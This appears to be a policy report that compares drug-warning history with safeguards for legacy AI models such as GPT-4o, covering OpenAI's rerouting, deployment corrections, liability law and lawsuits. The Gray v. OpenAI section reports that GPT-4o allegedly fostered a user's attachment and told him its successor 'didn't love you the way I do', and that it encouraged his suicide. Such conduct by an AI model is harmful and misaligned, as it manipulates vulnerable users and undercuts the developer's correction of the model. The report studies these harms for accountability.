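
Dusetzina et al. (2012) reviewed 49 studies of FDA warnings, covering 16 medicines or classes of medicine. Some warnings had strong and immediate effects, but many had a delayed effect or none. Warnings about a specific drug reduced its use the most. Warnings worked best when they were clear and the FDA repeated them over time.

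Telling prescribers exactly what to do also helps. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* examined prescribing in Scotland after UK regulators warned doctors in 2004 and 2009 about giving antipsychotic drugs to people with dementia. The researchers found much stronger evidence that the 2004 warning reduced prescribing, and they connect this difference to how the regulators designed and distributed the two warnings.

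Clear instructions weren't enough for troglitazone, though, whose label asked for twelve blood tests over a year. The difference may be how much effort the instructions require. A doctor can avoid prescribing two drugs together by making one decision, but a year of blood tests requires the doctor and patient to keep remembering every month, while the patient feels fine. A legacy model's warning to "take regular breaks" or "check important advice with a professional" is more like the blood tests, because it requires continual effort, often from someone who is upset or who trusts the model more than the warning.

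A warning can also reduce use more than it should. According to *Many Federal drug risk alerts fail to achieve the recommended changes*, some FDA warnings modestly reduced use among patients who weren't at risk. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* describes a 38% fall in Medicaid's use of varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, after the FDA warned about it. The researchers thought that a similar fall among US veterans might have harmed public health, presumably because people who could have quit kept smoking. An alarming notice on a legacy model could likewise drive away people the model was helping.

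After the cisapride warnings failed, the manufacturer, Janssen, restricted supply. By the end of 1999 there had been 341 reports of abnormal heart rhythms, including 80 deaths. Janssen announced that in July 2000 it would stop marketing the drug in the United States, but would still supply it to patients who met strict criteria and for whom nothing else worked (Pharmaceutical Online, *Janssen to Stop Marketing Cisapride*, 2000).

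Since 2007 the FDA has been able to require similar controls on a drug that stays on sale. It can make a company register patients, certify doctors and pharmacies, or limit where pharmacies may dispense the drug. By January 2021, 51 drugs or classes of drugs had such programmes. But *Patient and Caregiver Experiences With and Perceptions of Risk Evaluation and Mitigation* notes that little is known about whether these programmes make drug use safer.

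### Five kinds of restriction

A company that hosts a model can impose controls like these itself, without certifying anyone. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) sort the options into five kinds: limits on users, frequency of use, capabilities and permitted uses, and shutdown. They wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and had catastrophic risks in mind, such as help with making biological weapons. With some adapting, the same tools can address the more ordinary risks of a legacy model.

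The developer can limit who uses the model by blocking people who have misused it, or by blocking everyone except people on an approved list. An approved list suits a legacy model with a few known users who still depend on it, and is the closest equivalent of Janssen's restricted supply of cisapride. The developer can also set age limits or offer parental controls. In September 2025 OpenAI announced controls that let parents link their account to a teenager's, switch off memory and receive a notice if the system detects acute distress. Rules for how ChatGPT should behave with teenagers would be on by default. Parental controls protect only the teenagers whose parents set them up. Age limits require the developer to know users' ages, which may not be possible when people use the model anonymously through another company's companion app.

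**Limits on frequency** cap how many messages someone can send in an hour, how many people can use the model or how many applications can run on it. A daily limit might help someone who talks to GPT-4o for eight hours a day by directly reducing their exposure. It would do little about a single dangerous answer, and it could cut someone off during a crisis unless another model took over. A cap on the number of people using each companion app could stop the app from signing up new users to the old model. OpenAI's reminders to take a break during long sessions are a milder measure and, like a drug label, depend on the user's cooperation.

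Developers can limit a deployed model's capabilities with a filter, a separate program that checks a user's message before the model receives it or the model's reply before the user sees it. O'Brien and colleagues give malware and the genetic sequences of viruses as examples of what a filter could catch. Flattery is much harder to filter, because a reply such as "you're right to trust your instincts" is harmless in most conversations but dangerous in a few.

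The developer can also reduce how much earlier text the model takes into account, or restart the conversation after a set number of messages. Either change could interrupt a spiral in which the model and the user reinforce each other's beliefs. But it could also erase a user's earlier mention of suicide, which the model needs to respond safely.

Retraining the model goes further. O'Brien and colleagues include it, but note that the usual method, training on human feedback, makes a model less likely to give dangerous replies without removing its ability to produce them. Retraining also undermines the reason for keeping a legacy model, since its users want its existing behaviour.

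An easier option, which O'Brien and colleagues don't list separately, is to change the default instructions, the text that the developer places before every conversation and that the user normally doesn't see. The developer can rewrite them in an afternoon, for example to tell the model not to confirm a user's belief that strangers are following them, and can undo the change just as fast. However, the model may follow the instructions less reliably as a conversation grows longer, and companies that use the API usually write their own.

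**Limits on uses.** The developer can forbid high-stakes uses, offer a version trained for one narrow task, or stop the model from browsing the web and operating other software. Removing these tools would do little to make GPT-4o safer for a lonely user, but it would make a model like Mythos 5 much safer, because its worst recorded behaviour involved acting on real computer systems. A ban on certain uses works only if the developer checks what its customers are doing.

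Shutdown ranges from taking one model off the market to removing several versions, destroying the model, or barring its return until an independent reviewer approves. O'Brien and colleagues point to two early examples. Microsoft removed its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta removed its science model Galactica after three days, before other companies had time to build much on either. O'Brien and colleagues worried that developers would hesitate more once people depended on a model. With a legacy model, people have had years to become dependent.

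The developer can combine these measures. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, a company discovers that people are using its model for a political destabilisation campaign. It limits how many requests each customer can send, but exempts approved customers such as emergency services. In another, attackers find ways past a model's filters faster than the company can fix them, so the company shuts off access for everybody. It considers exempting approved customers but decides against it because attackers could break into their accounts.

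The framework is a plan and does not report how well the measures work. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists deployment corrections among the problems researchers still have to solve.

### How OpenAI rerouted GPT-4o's sensitive conversations

The best-known attempt to keep a legacy model while limiting its risks began about seven weeks after OpenAI restored GPT-4o. ChatGPT already had a router, software that decides which model answers a message. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that the router would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, and OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) reports that in the company's tests they followed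 safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

Users had noticed by the end of the month, and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI had started testing the system. He said that the router worked message by message and that each switch was temporary (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Someone using GPT-4o could therefore receive one reply from another model after mentioning a bereavement, then return to GPT-4o. ChatGPT would identify the active model if asked.

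OpenAI soon changed where it sent sensitive messages. Its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (October 2025) explains that those from people who had chosen a non-reasoning model, such as GPT-4o, would go to GPT-5 Instant so that help arrived faster. OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October to respond better to distress.

Routing is a compromise that keeps GPT-4o for brainstorming and everyday chat and uses the successor only when the older model's weaknesses matter most. Keeman and Keeman found that GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis, which supports using the successor when a user may be in crisis. The same tests suggest, though, that a router should not send every medical question to the newer model.

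#### Why users objected

Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that many of the angriest users were paying customers who couldn't turn the router off and often couldn't tell when it had acted. One complained of "silent overrides" and called the menu of models "basically UI theater". Nield compared this to watching television with the parental controls locked on in a house without children.

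The posts that Wu collected from the Keep4o campaign suggest that quality mattered at least as much as choice. Wu counted 5,746 posts that demanded an end to changes to the model's behavior, a category that covers routing and other safety mechanisms and settings. About 39% of these posts cited the lack of an equivalent replacement, 30% cited GPT-4o's style or the quality of its replies, and only 15% cited users' rights. Some of these posters might have accepted the router if its replies had been better.

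Many of the switches were probably unnecessary, too. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and notes that a system that catches a useful share of rare cases will also flag some harmless ones. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the messages with such signs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest (both rates are invented). Among a million messages, it would correctly flag 450 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so roughly 22 of every 23 switches would be mistakes. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% would still leave about two mistakes for every correct switch.

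A developer can reasonably tolerate many false alarms, because a mistaken switch gives the user an unwanted reply, while a missed crisis can end in death. That makes it more important to be open about them. OpenAI could have labelled each rerouted reply with the name of the model that wrote it and given users a button to report a mistake. A label might make someone in distress feel singled out, but discovering later that OpenAI had secretly switched models seems worse. Letting people turn off the router is harder to defend, because the users most attached to GPT-4o might be the first to do so.

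#### What is known about the effect

OpenAI hasn't published a figure for how much harm the routing prevented. Its October report lists rerouting as one of several changes, alongside the new version of GPT-5, wider access to crisis hotlines and reminders to take breaks. The 52% reduction in undesired answers about suicide and self-harm applies when the new GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o for every message, but a router replaces GPT-4o only for the messages it catches.

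A rough estimate is still possible. Routing reduces GPT-4o's bad answers by *d* × *r*, where *d* is the share of those answers that would have been replies to messages the router catches, and *r* is the reduction in bad answers when the newer model handles those messages. With *r* at 52% and *d* at 60%, the reduction is about 31%. The value of *d* is probably lower than the detector's overall success rate, because the detector and GPT-4o are both likely to fail on messages that only hint at a crisis.

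The 52% figure is uncertain because it rests on 630 responses and because, across the three areas OpenAI studied, pairs of clinicians agreed on whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. It also applies to the October version of GPT-5, not to the models that received messages in the first days of routing.

OpenAI may have better evidence. If it introduced the router to some users before others, it could compare how often conversations in the two groups became more dangerous after the first sign of distress. It has been unable to collect more evidence since 13 February 2026, when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

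### Where enforced safeguards fall short

A drug label protects a patient only if the doctor, the pharmacist and often the patient act on it. OpenAI's router applied to every ChatGPT conversation at once and needed no one's cooperation. *Coprescribing and Codispensing of Cisapride and Contraindicated Drugs* found that the same doctor had written both prescriptions in 50% of the dangerous pairs, while the same pharmacy had dispensed both in 89%, which made the pharmacy the better place to stop them. An AI developer is in a similar position because it supplies every reply, and its router's decisions take effect automatically, whereas a pharmacist can dismiss an alert.

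However, enforcement works only on harm that a safeguard detects, and sometimes no single message reveals the danger. A request that looks ordinary can mean something different if the same person wrote about suicide an hour earlier. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to give more weight to earlier warning signs in a long conversation. The rate of safe responses improved by 50% in test cases about suicide and self-harm, but by only 16% in cases about harming others.

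For risks that span several conversations, ChatGPT relies on short notes about safety context that a separate model writes and ChatGPT keeps for a limited time. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, these notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. Some notes evidently contain mistakes, which could make ChatGPT treat someone as suicidal or violent without that person knowing why. In ordinary conversations, people showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes.

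OpenAI described these measures three months after GPT-4o left ChatGPT, and they cover only self-harm and harm to others. Emotional dependence and delusion, the harms for which GPT-4o is best known, can build up over weeks even when each reply seems kind. A router that assesses each message separately might intervene only at the worst moments. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week, but only 0.03% of messages, show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT.

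Turley announced the router as a ChatGPT feature, so it did not cover companion apps that ran on GPT-4o through the API. Extending it to them would be difficult because OpenAI receives only the text that the app company sends, and may not know which requests come from the same person or whether that person is 15. Substituting another model would also break OpenAI's promise of an unchanging snapshot. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers reserve the right to impose restrictions in their contracts and agree on a fallback with customers in advance. For a legacy model with a known weakness, the developer could set conditions for continued access that depend on how the model is used. It could require a companion app to detect signs of a crisis and pass those conversations to a safer model, without requiring the same of a company that sorts invoices.

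None of these safeguards helps once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone running a copy can remove the filters. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework for this reason.

### Signs that a safeguard has failed

The developer should decide what would count as failure before it adds the safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues recommend setting triggers in advance, some automatic and some that leave the decision to a person. Otherwise the developer can treat each disappointing result as a reason for one more adjustment. The troglitazone label, for example, went from requiring six blood tests to eight and then twelve, while most patients were missing the tests already required.

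Monitoring also has to measure whether a warning or safeguard works. The FDA could confirm that the cisapride warning had gone out, but Smalley and colleagues had to examine patients' records to discover that prescribing had barely changed. Similarly, an AI developer needs to know about the messages a filter didn't block, because the number it blocked shows only that the filter is running.

Reviewing a random sample of conversations is a slow way to find out how often a safeguard fails. If reviewers check *n* conversations and find no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A clean sample of 3,000 can't rule out one failure in every 1,000 conversations. And if 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thinking, a random sample of 3,000 messages would contain only one or two such messages on average. The developer would learn more by reviewing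 conversations that the detector almost flagged and checking whether the safeguard acted in known incidents.

| Sign of failure | How the developer could find it |
|---|---|
| With its safeguards on, the legacy model still causes clearly more serious harm than the successor | Compare the two products as people actually use them, not just the underlying models |
| The safeguard misses serious cases | Trace complaints, emergencies and lawsuits back to the conversations |
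| People get round it faster than staff can repair it | Record how long each known weakness stays open |
| Harm builds up without any reply that a filter would block | Survey long-term users over several months, with their consent |
| The riskiest use happens where the safeguard doesn't operate | Require API customers to report what they use the model for |

One bad result might justify a repair. If any of the first three problems persists after a serious attempt to fix it, the developer should withdraw the model from the uses that carry the risk. The fourth problem calls for a different measure, such as a time limit, and for withdrawal if that doesn't help. The fifth may require ending only the unprotected access. In that case, OpenAI could have removed GPT-4o from companion apps and kept it in ChatGPT behind a router, but it did the reverse.

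A safeguard can also work so well that there is little reason to keep the model. If a router has to take over most emotional conversations, the people who stayed with GPT-4o for those conversations lose most of what they wanted. They still face any risks the router misses, and the developer still has to maintain both models.

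## What the law requires for older models

Neither American nor European law requires a developer to withdraw a model just because a safer one exists. But a developer that keeps the older model may have to compensate people it injures, and they can cite the successor as proof that a safer model was possible. The strength of that argument depends largely on when the injury happened and whether the court considers a chatbot a product.

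### The American test for a defective design

In most US states, strict liability lets an injured person win damages from a manufacturer by proving that its product was defective, without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The best-known summary of the rules, the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), isn't law, but many courts follow it. Under section 2, a design is defective if the seller could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a "reasonable alternative design", and the product is "not reasonably safe" without it.

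The alternative has to be practical. A chatbot that refused every conversation about feelings would never encourage a delusion, but few people would want it. The Restatement's commentary also lets courts consider how a change would affect the range of products available to consumers. OpenAI could cite this in defense of GPT-4o, since some subscribers preferred its style to GPT-5's.

Plaintiffs often have to rely on an expert's description of an alternative that the manufacturer never built. Such an alternative may be especially hard to describe for a language model. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) points out that no programmer writes a model's individual replies, so nobody can identify the instruction that should have been different. A successor avoids much of this difficulty because the developer has already built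 it and offered it to the same customers, and a jury doesn't need to understand why it behaves better.

The injured person still has to show that the successor would probably have prevented the injury. That could be difficult if the successor is the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI launched in August 2025, because most of its replies in the company's hardest mental health tests were unsatisfactory.

California, where families have brought most of the lawsuits over GPT-4o, is more favourable to plaintiffs. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the state Supreme Court held that a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the risk-benefit test, a plaintiff only has to show that the design caused the injury. The manufacturer then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury can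 consider whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what drawbacks it would have had.

Under the Restatement, a product is defective only if it was defective when the seller sold or distributed it. A car sold in 2020 doesn't become defective because the 2025 model has better brakes. It's less clear when a developer distributes a hosted model. If distribution happens only on the day of release, GPT-5 has little bearing on whether GPT-4o is defective, because GPT-4o came out 15 months earlier. If the developer distributes the model again each time a subscriber pays for another month, it is supplying the old design while a better one is available. The second view fits the technology better, because every reply comes from the developer's own machines, but the law appears to be unsettled.

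### Warnings and recalls after the sale

Under section 10 of the Restatement, a seller can be liable for failing to warn people about a danger after they have bought the product. The duty arises when all of these conditions hold:

- The seller knows, or ought to know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- The seller can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
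- The seller can reach them effectively, and they can act on the warning.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

OpenAI would have trouble arguing that a warning was impractical, because it can show a message to everyone who opens an older model in ChatGPT. A car maker, by contrast, may struggle to find the third owner of an old vehicle. People who use GPT-4o through another company's app are harder to reach, though OpenAI could warn that company. The main dispute would be about how much OpenAI knew and how great the risk was.

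The duty to recall a product is much narrower. Under Section 11, a seller is liable only for unreasonably handling a recall that the government ordered under a specific law or that the seller chose to begin. The commentary explains that many products become safer with each redesign, and that manufacturers would face enormous costs if every improvement required them to recall earlier versions.

A plaintiff might argue that OpenAI began a recall when it removed GPT-4o in August 2025, and unreasonably abandoned that recall when it brought the model back. This argument looks weak because OpenAI did not present the removal as a response to danger. But the reason for keeping the duty to recall narrow is also weak for hosted models, because a developer that stops running an old model doesn't have to track anything down and may even save money.

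California goes further than section 11. Its standard jury instructions allow a finding of negligence if a manufacturer learns after the sale that its product is dangerous and doesn't recall or repair it when a reasonable manufacturer would have. A plaintiff there could argue that a reasonable developer would have moved people to the successor. The plaintiff would still need evidence that the older model was dangerous, beyond the existence of a better successor.

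### Whether a jury can hear about the successor

In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the plaintiff blamed an accident on the aluminium gear box of a Scout, an off-road vehicle. After the accident, International Harvester began making the part from malleable iron. California's evidence law bars a plaintiff from using a precaution taken after an accident to prove negligence. The state's Supreme Court held that this bar doesn't apply to strict liability claims, so the jury could hear about the iron gear box.

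International Harvester argued that a company may decide not to improve its product if it knows the improvement will become evidence against it. The court thought this unrealistic for a mass producer, because a company that left a defect alone would keep injuring people and face many more lawsuits, as well as damage to its reputation.

Federal courts follow the opposite rule. Since 1997, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has barred plaintiffs from using later precautions to prove a defect, as well as negligence. Plaintiffs can still use this evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies it.

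Both rules cover only measures that a company takes after the injury. If the successor is already on sale when a user is harmed, neither rule prevents the jury from hearing about it. A developer that keeps an older model available therefore has a weaker position for injuries that happen after the successor's release than for those that happened before.

The court's reasoning in *Ault* seems even stronger for AI developers, which release successors every few months for commercial reasons and are unlikely to stop because of a rule of evidence. The rule may have more effect on what they publish. OpenAI's October 2025 comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o was useful to anyone judging the two models, including lawyers suing over GPT-4o. A developer worried about such use might publish fewer comparisons or avoid mentioning safety when it retires a model. It would gain little from keeping an older model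 available just to avoid seeming to admit a fault, because anyone the model later injured would have a stronger case.

### Europe's rule on better products

Under Article 7 of the European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), a product is not defective "for the sole reason that a better product" is on the market, whether the better one appeared before or after it. The same applies if the better product is an update or upgrade.

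Because of the word "sole", a court can still find an older model defective on other evidence if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the successor may help to show what was achievable. This brings European law closer to that of the United States, where an alternative design isn't enough either if the older product is reasonably safe. European law differs more from California's, under which a manufacturer may have to justify its older design. In Europe, the injured person has to prove the defect, although courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can sometimes presume a defect.

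For most products, a European court will consider what people could expect when the product went on sale. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product after that, the court will instead consider what people could expect when that control ended. A developer keeps control of a hosted model for as long as it runs the model, so what people are entitled to expect of an unchanged model can rise over the years.

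The Directive also covers missing updates. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect comes from the lack of an update that was needed to keep the product safe and was within the manufacturer's control. The Directive doesn't itself require companies to issue updates. But if a developer builds a filter that catches dangerous replies and adds it to the successor but not to an older model it still hosts, someone harmed by the older model could blame the missing filter. That is a stronger argument than the existence of a safer successor.

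The Directive's definition of "product" includes software and AI systems, whether people install them or use them over the internet. It excludes information as such, and free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. The harms covered include death, physical injury and medically recognised damage to psychological health. Someone with a diagnosed psychosis could therefore claim, but only feeling misled by a chatbot probably wouldn't be enough.

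The Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to put it into national law. Models already on sale, including GPT-4o's last snapshots, remain under the 1985 directive it replaces. The 1985 directive has a similar rule about better products, but lawyers disagree about whether that directive covers software. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper wasn't a defective product merely because it printed inaccurate health advice that injured a reader. A developer could argue that a chatbot's inaccurate reply should be treated the same way.

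A substantial modification made after the new rules start to apply can bring an existing product under them. A model that the developer keeps changing may therefore become subject to the new rules, while a fixed snapshot stays under the old ones. As a result, people who use older snapshots have less certain protection, and developers have a small reason not to modify those snapshots.

### What European authorities can order

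The EU's AI Act (2024) lets authorities take AI systems off the market. In the Act, "withdrawal" means preventing further supply, while "recall" includes disabling a system that customers already have. Ending everyone's access to a hosted model would probably involve both.

Article 20 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as software for choosing job applicants or assessing credit, to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall any system they have reason to think breaks the Act. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for most listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market when the rules begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A company can therefore avoid the duties for an old hiring tool by not significantly changing its design, even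 if its newer tool has to meet them. General chatbots such as ChatGPT are not on the high-risk list.

Article 79 covers AI systems more broadly. An authority with sufficient reason to think a system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system does not comply with the Act, the authority must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. The European Commission's AI Office can use the same powers over a chatbot that a company builds on its own model.

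These powers apply only if the Act is breached, and few of its rules concern the harms that GPT-4o's critics describe. The most relevant is a ban on "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. An authority could try to apply the ban to a model that flatters users into dependence, but it would have to show that the manipulation was purposeful. That would be harder to show because OpenAI reversed its most flattering update within days.

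A safer successor would not help the authority much. The EU's market surveillance regulation (2019/1020), which also covers AI systems, bars authorities from concluding that a product presents a serious risk merely because less risky products are available. A similar rule would have weakened the FDA's case against terfenadine.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models, such as GPT-4o, rather than to the products that companies build on them. The European Commission may ask a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before making a request, it may hold talks with the developer and make any resulting promises by the developer binding. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026. The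 Act requires only that a request be "necessary and appropriate", so the Commission has some freedom to consider a successor but little guidance on how much weight to give it.

Developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. GPT-4o qualifies for this grace period, but GPT-5 was released five days too late, so for two years the Act is more lenient towards the older model than towards its intended replacement. OpenAI plans to shut off GPT-4o's last API snapshots in January 2027, so it will probably never have to make the model comply.

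### State laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar aims. Neither law requires a developer to compare an older model with its successor or to retire it by a certain date.

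The California law requires a public report when a developer releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an existing one. Keeping an unchanged model on sale doesn't require one. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, or cause over $1 billion in damage. Separate suicides after conversations with a chatbot don't fit that definition, even if there are more than 50.

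Another California law (SB 243, 2025) is more relevant to people who use an older model for companionship. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, including by directing users at risk to crisis services. The requirement applies regardless of the model's age, and people harmed by a violation can sue. A companion app that still runs on an old snapshot of GPT-4o must therefore have this procedure or stop offering the chatbot in California.

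### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a San Francisco Superior Court order dated 3 February, put twelve California suits under one judge. OpenAI supported the coordination, but two plaintiffs opposed it, including the father of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025. By 1 December 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 coordinated suits before him, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The suits remain pending, and no court has found their allegations proven.

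The first plaintiffs to ask for coordination said their cases involved the same version of the same product. They alleged that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing and failed to warn people about its risks. They also blamed features that they said encouraged dependence, including human-like mannerisms, flattery and a memory that stored intimate details.

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. If the court agrees, the strict liability claims could fail, since product liability law generally covers goods. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that courts have usually treated software as a service. Such a ruling might not decide the whole case, because the families also make other claims, such as ordinary negligence, although an article in the National Law Review says it would be "dispositive".

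The main precedent for the families is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a mother sued the maker of Character.AI over her son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Courts have also disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. One California judge dismissed a claim against Facebook because the platform was more like a service than a product, while a federal judge in the same state examined each feature separately, according to the National Law Review.

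This distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot than to an app with an endless feed of other people's posts. A memory function is clearly a design feature. A tendency to flatter comes partly from OpenAI's training, but users encounter it only in what the model writes. OpenAI could also argue that the First Amendment protects the replies as speech, or that they are covered by Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from claims over other people's content. The judge in *Garcia* was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that early stage. Section 230 looks like a poor fit because OpenAI's own model writes the replies.

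The dates of the deaths affect how useful GPT-5 is as evidence of a safer design.

| Suit | Death | GPT-4o's position in ChatGPT at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier | July 2025 | In use, with GPT-5 not yet released |
| Gray | November 2025 | Available to subscribers, with GPT-5 as the default |
| Habib | April 2026 | Retired two months earlier |

Kristie Carrier's daughter Alice died about five weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5. Tech Justice Law's complaint in her case, *Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation*, makes seven claims, including design defect and failure to warn. GPT-5 counts as a later precaution, so *Ault* would matter if Carrier wanted to use GPT-5 as evidence. But Carrier also compares GPT-4o with what came before it. When Alice mentioned suicidal thoughts in March 2024, ChatGPT allegedly replied appropriately and suggested a crisis line. Carrier alleges that later updates made ChatGPT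 more flattering and human-like, and that in 2025 GPT-4o agreed with Alice's reluctance to call a crisis line. If that is right, the safer alternative was an older design that OpenAI already had.

Charbel Habib is suing OpenAI over the death of his 15-year-old son Mathias, whose conversations with ChatGPT allegedly turned to suicide in late March 2026. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT by then, so a later model almost certainly wrote those replies. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, expects the suit to join the coordinated cases, which it says concern GPT-4o's design and deployment. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports the father's view that ChatGPT made Mathias believe a person of his character was bound to suffer. Whatever the court decides, the case is a reason not to assume that retiring GPT-4o ended the risk.

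A federal judge has declined to let a similar state-court case delay Emily Lyons' suit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. Eight state attorneys general also sued the company in October 2026, following Florida in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, and that they cite flattery by some models as evidence that it tried to build dependence. These suits focus more on what OpenAI told the public than on whether it should have retired a particular model sooner.

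### Gray v. OpenAI

Stephanie Gray's suit comes closest to testing whether a developer is responsible for keeping an older model available after releasing its successor. Her son, Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old in Colorado, died by suicide. Police found his body on 2 November 2025, almost three months after OpenAI released GPT-5.

Gray alleges that Gordon was using GPT-4o. The complaint, as quoted in Futurism's *ChatGPT Killed a Man After OpenAI Brought Back “Inherently Dangerous” GPT-4o* (2026), describes a long attachment. By the end of 2024, Gordon called the chatbot "Juniper", and it called him "Seeker". When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, Gordon found the new model cold and stopped using ChatGPT for several days, according to Harrison Dupré's *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths* (2026).

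On 12 August, Gordon greeted the return of "the old model Juniper". GPT-4o allegedly replied that it had "felt the break" too, and that GPT-5 "didn't love you the way I do". If the transcript is accurate, the older model was giving an attached user emotional reasons not to accept its replacement. A warning or a menu of models, offered instead of withdrawal, would have had to compete with those reasons.

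Later that month, Gordon asked about Adam Raine's death and said Raine's conversations resembled his own. The chatbot acknowledged the danger of such intimacy but told him their relationship was different. On 8 October he began a conversation that ran to 289 pages. Gray alleges that ChatGPT used it to romanticise death and encourage his suicide, even though he had said he wanted to live. Futurism, which read the whole conversation, found only one mention of a suicide hotline.

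OpenAI called the death "a very tragic situation" and told CBS News that it was reviewing the filings (*ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*). It also said it had continued to improve ChatGPT's training to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support, and was working with mental health clinicians.

Gray's claims include product liability, failure to warn and wrongful death. According to Courthouse News' *Mother says ChatGPT used son’s favorite book to encourage his suicide*, she wants punitive damages and an order requiring safeguards, such as prominent warnings and an automatic end to conversations about suicide. She sued about two weeks before OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o. The safeguards that Courthouse News lists would have made the model safer without requiring OpenAI to withdraw it.

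GPT-5 was already the default when Gordon died, so evidence about it is not evidence of a precaution taken after his death. OpenAI had also updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October, five days before the long conversation began. The updated model is a better comparison for Gray than the August version of GPT-5, which had poor mental health scores. If the updated model would probably have recognised the danger, OpenAI will have to explain why it kept offering the older one to someone like Gordon.

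OpenAI may dispute how much the chatbot contributed, since Gordon was already seeing a therapist and a psychiatrist and had been through the end of a long relationship. It could also point out that he disliked GPT-5 enough to stop using ChatGPT, and argue that he might have gone to another service if it had not brought GPT-4o back, though that argument relies on a guess about what he would have done.

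OpenAI was already testing its router by late September 2025, so the successor may have written some of the replies in Gordon's October conversation. If it did, Gray's case against GPT-4o in particular is weaker, though her case against ChatGPT as a whole may not be. If the router never switched models in a conversation like this one, it failed at its main task. OpenAI's records should show which model wrote each reply.

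### The argument about bringing GPT-4o back

Tech Justice Law, then called the Tech Justice Law Project, argues that OpenAI made things worse by restoring GPT-4o. In the group's *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026), its director, Meetali Jain, said that OpenAI had ignored warning signs when it brought the model back, and had "further profited from a defective model" by offering it only to subscribers. Jain also noted that OpenAI announced the model's retirement the day before a court hearing on combining the lawsuits, and suggested that the company wanted to limit its liability before going public.

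OpenAI's restoration of GPT-4o could matter most for punitive damages, which punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim. To win them in California, a plaintiff has to prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and malice can include a conscious disregard for people's safety. Removing a product and then choosing to sell it again is more deliberate than neglecting to withdraw it. The payments also support the view that OpenAI was distributing GPT-4o anew each month, when it had a successor to offer instead.

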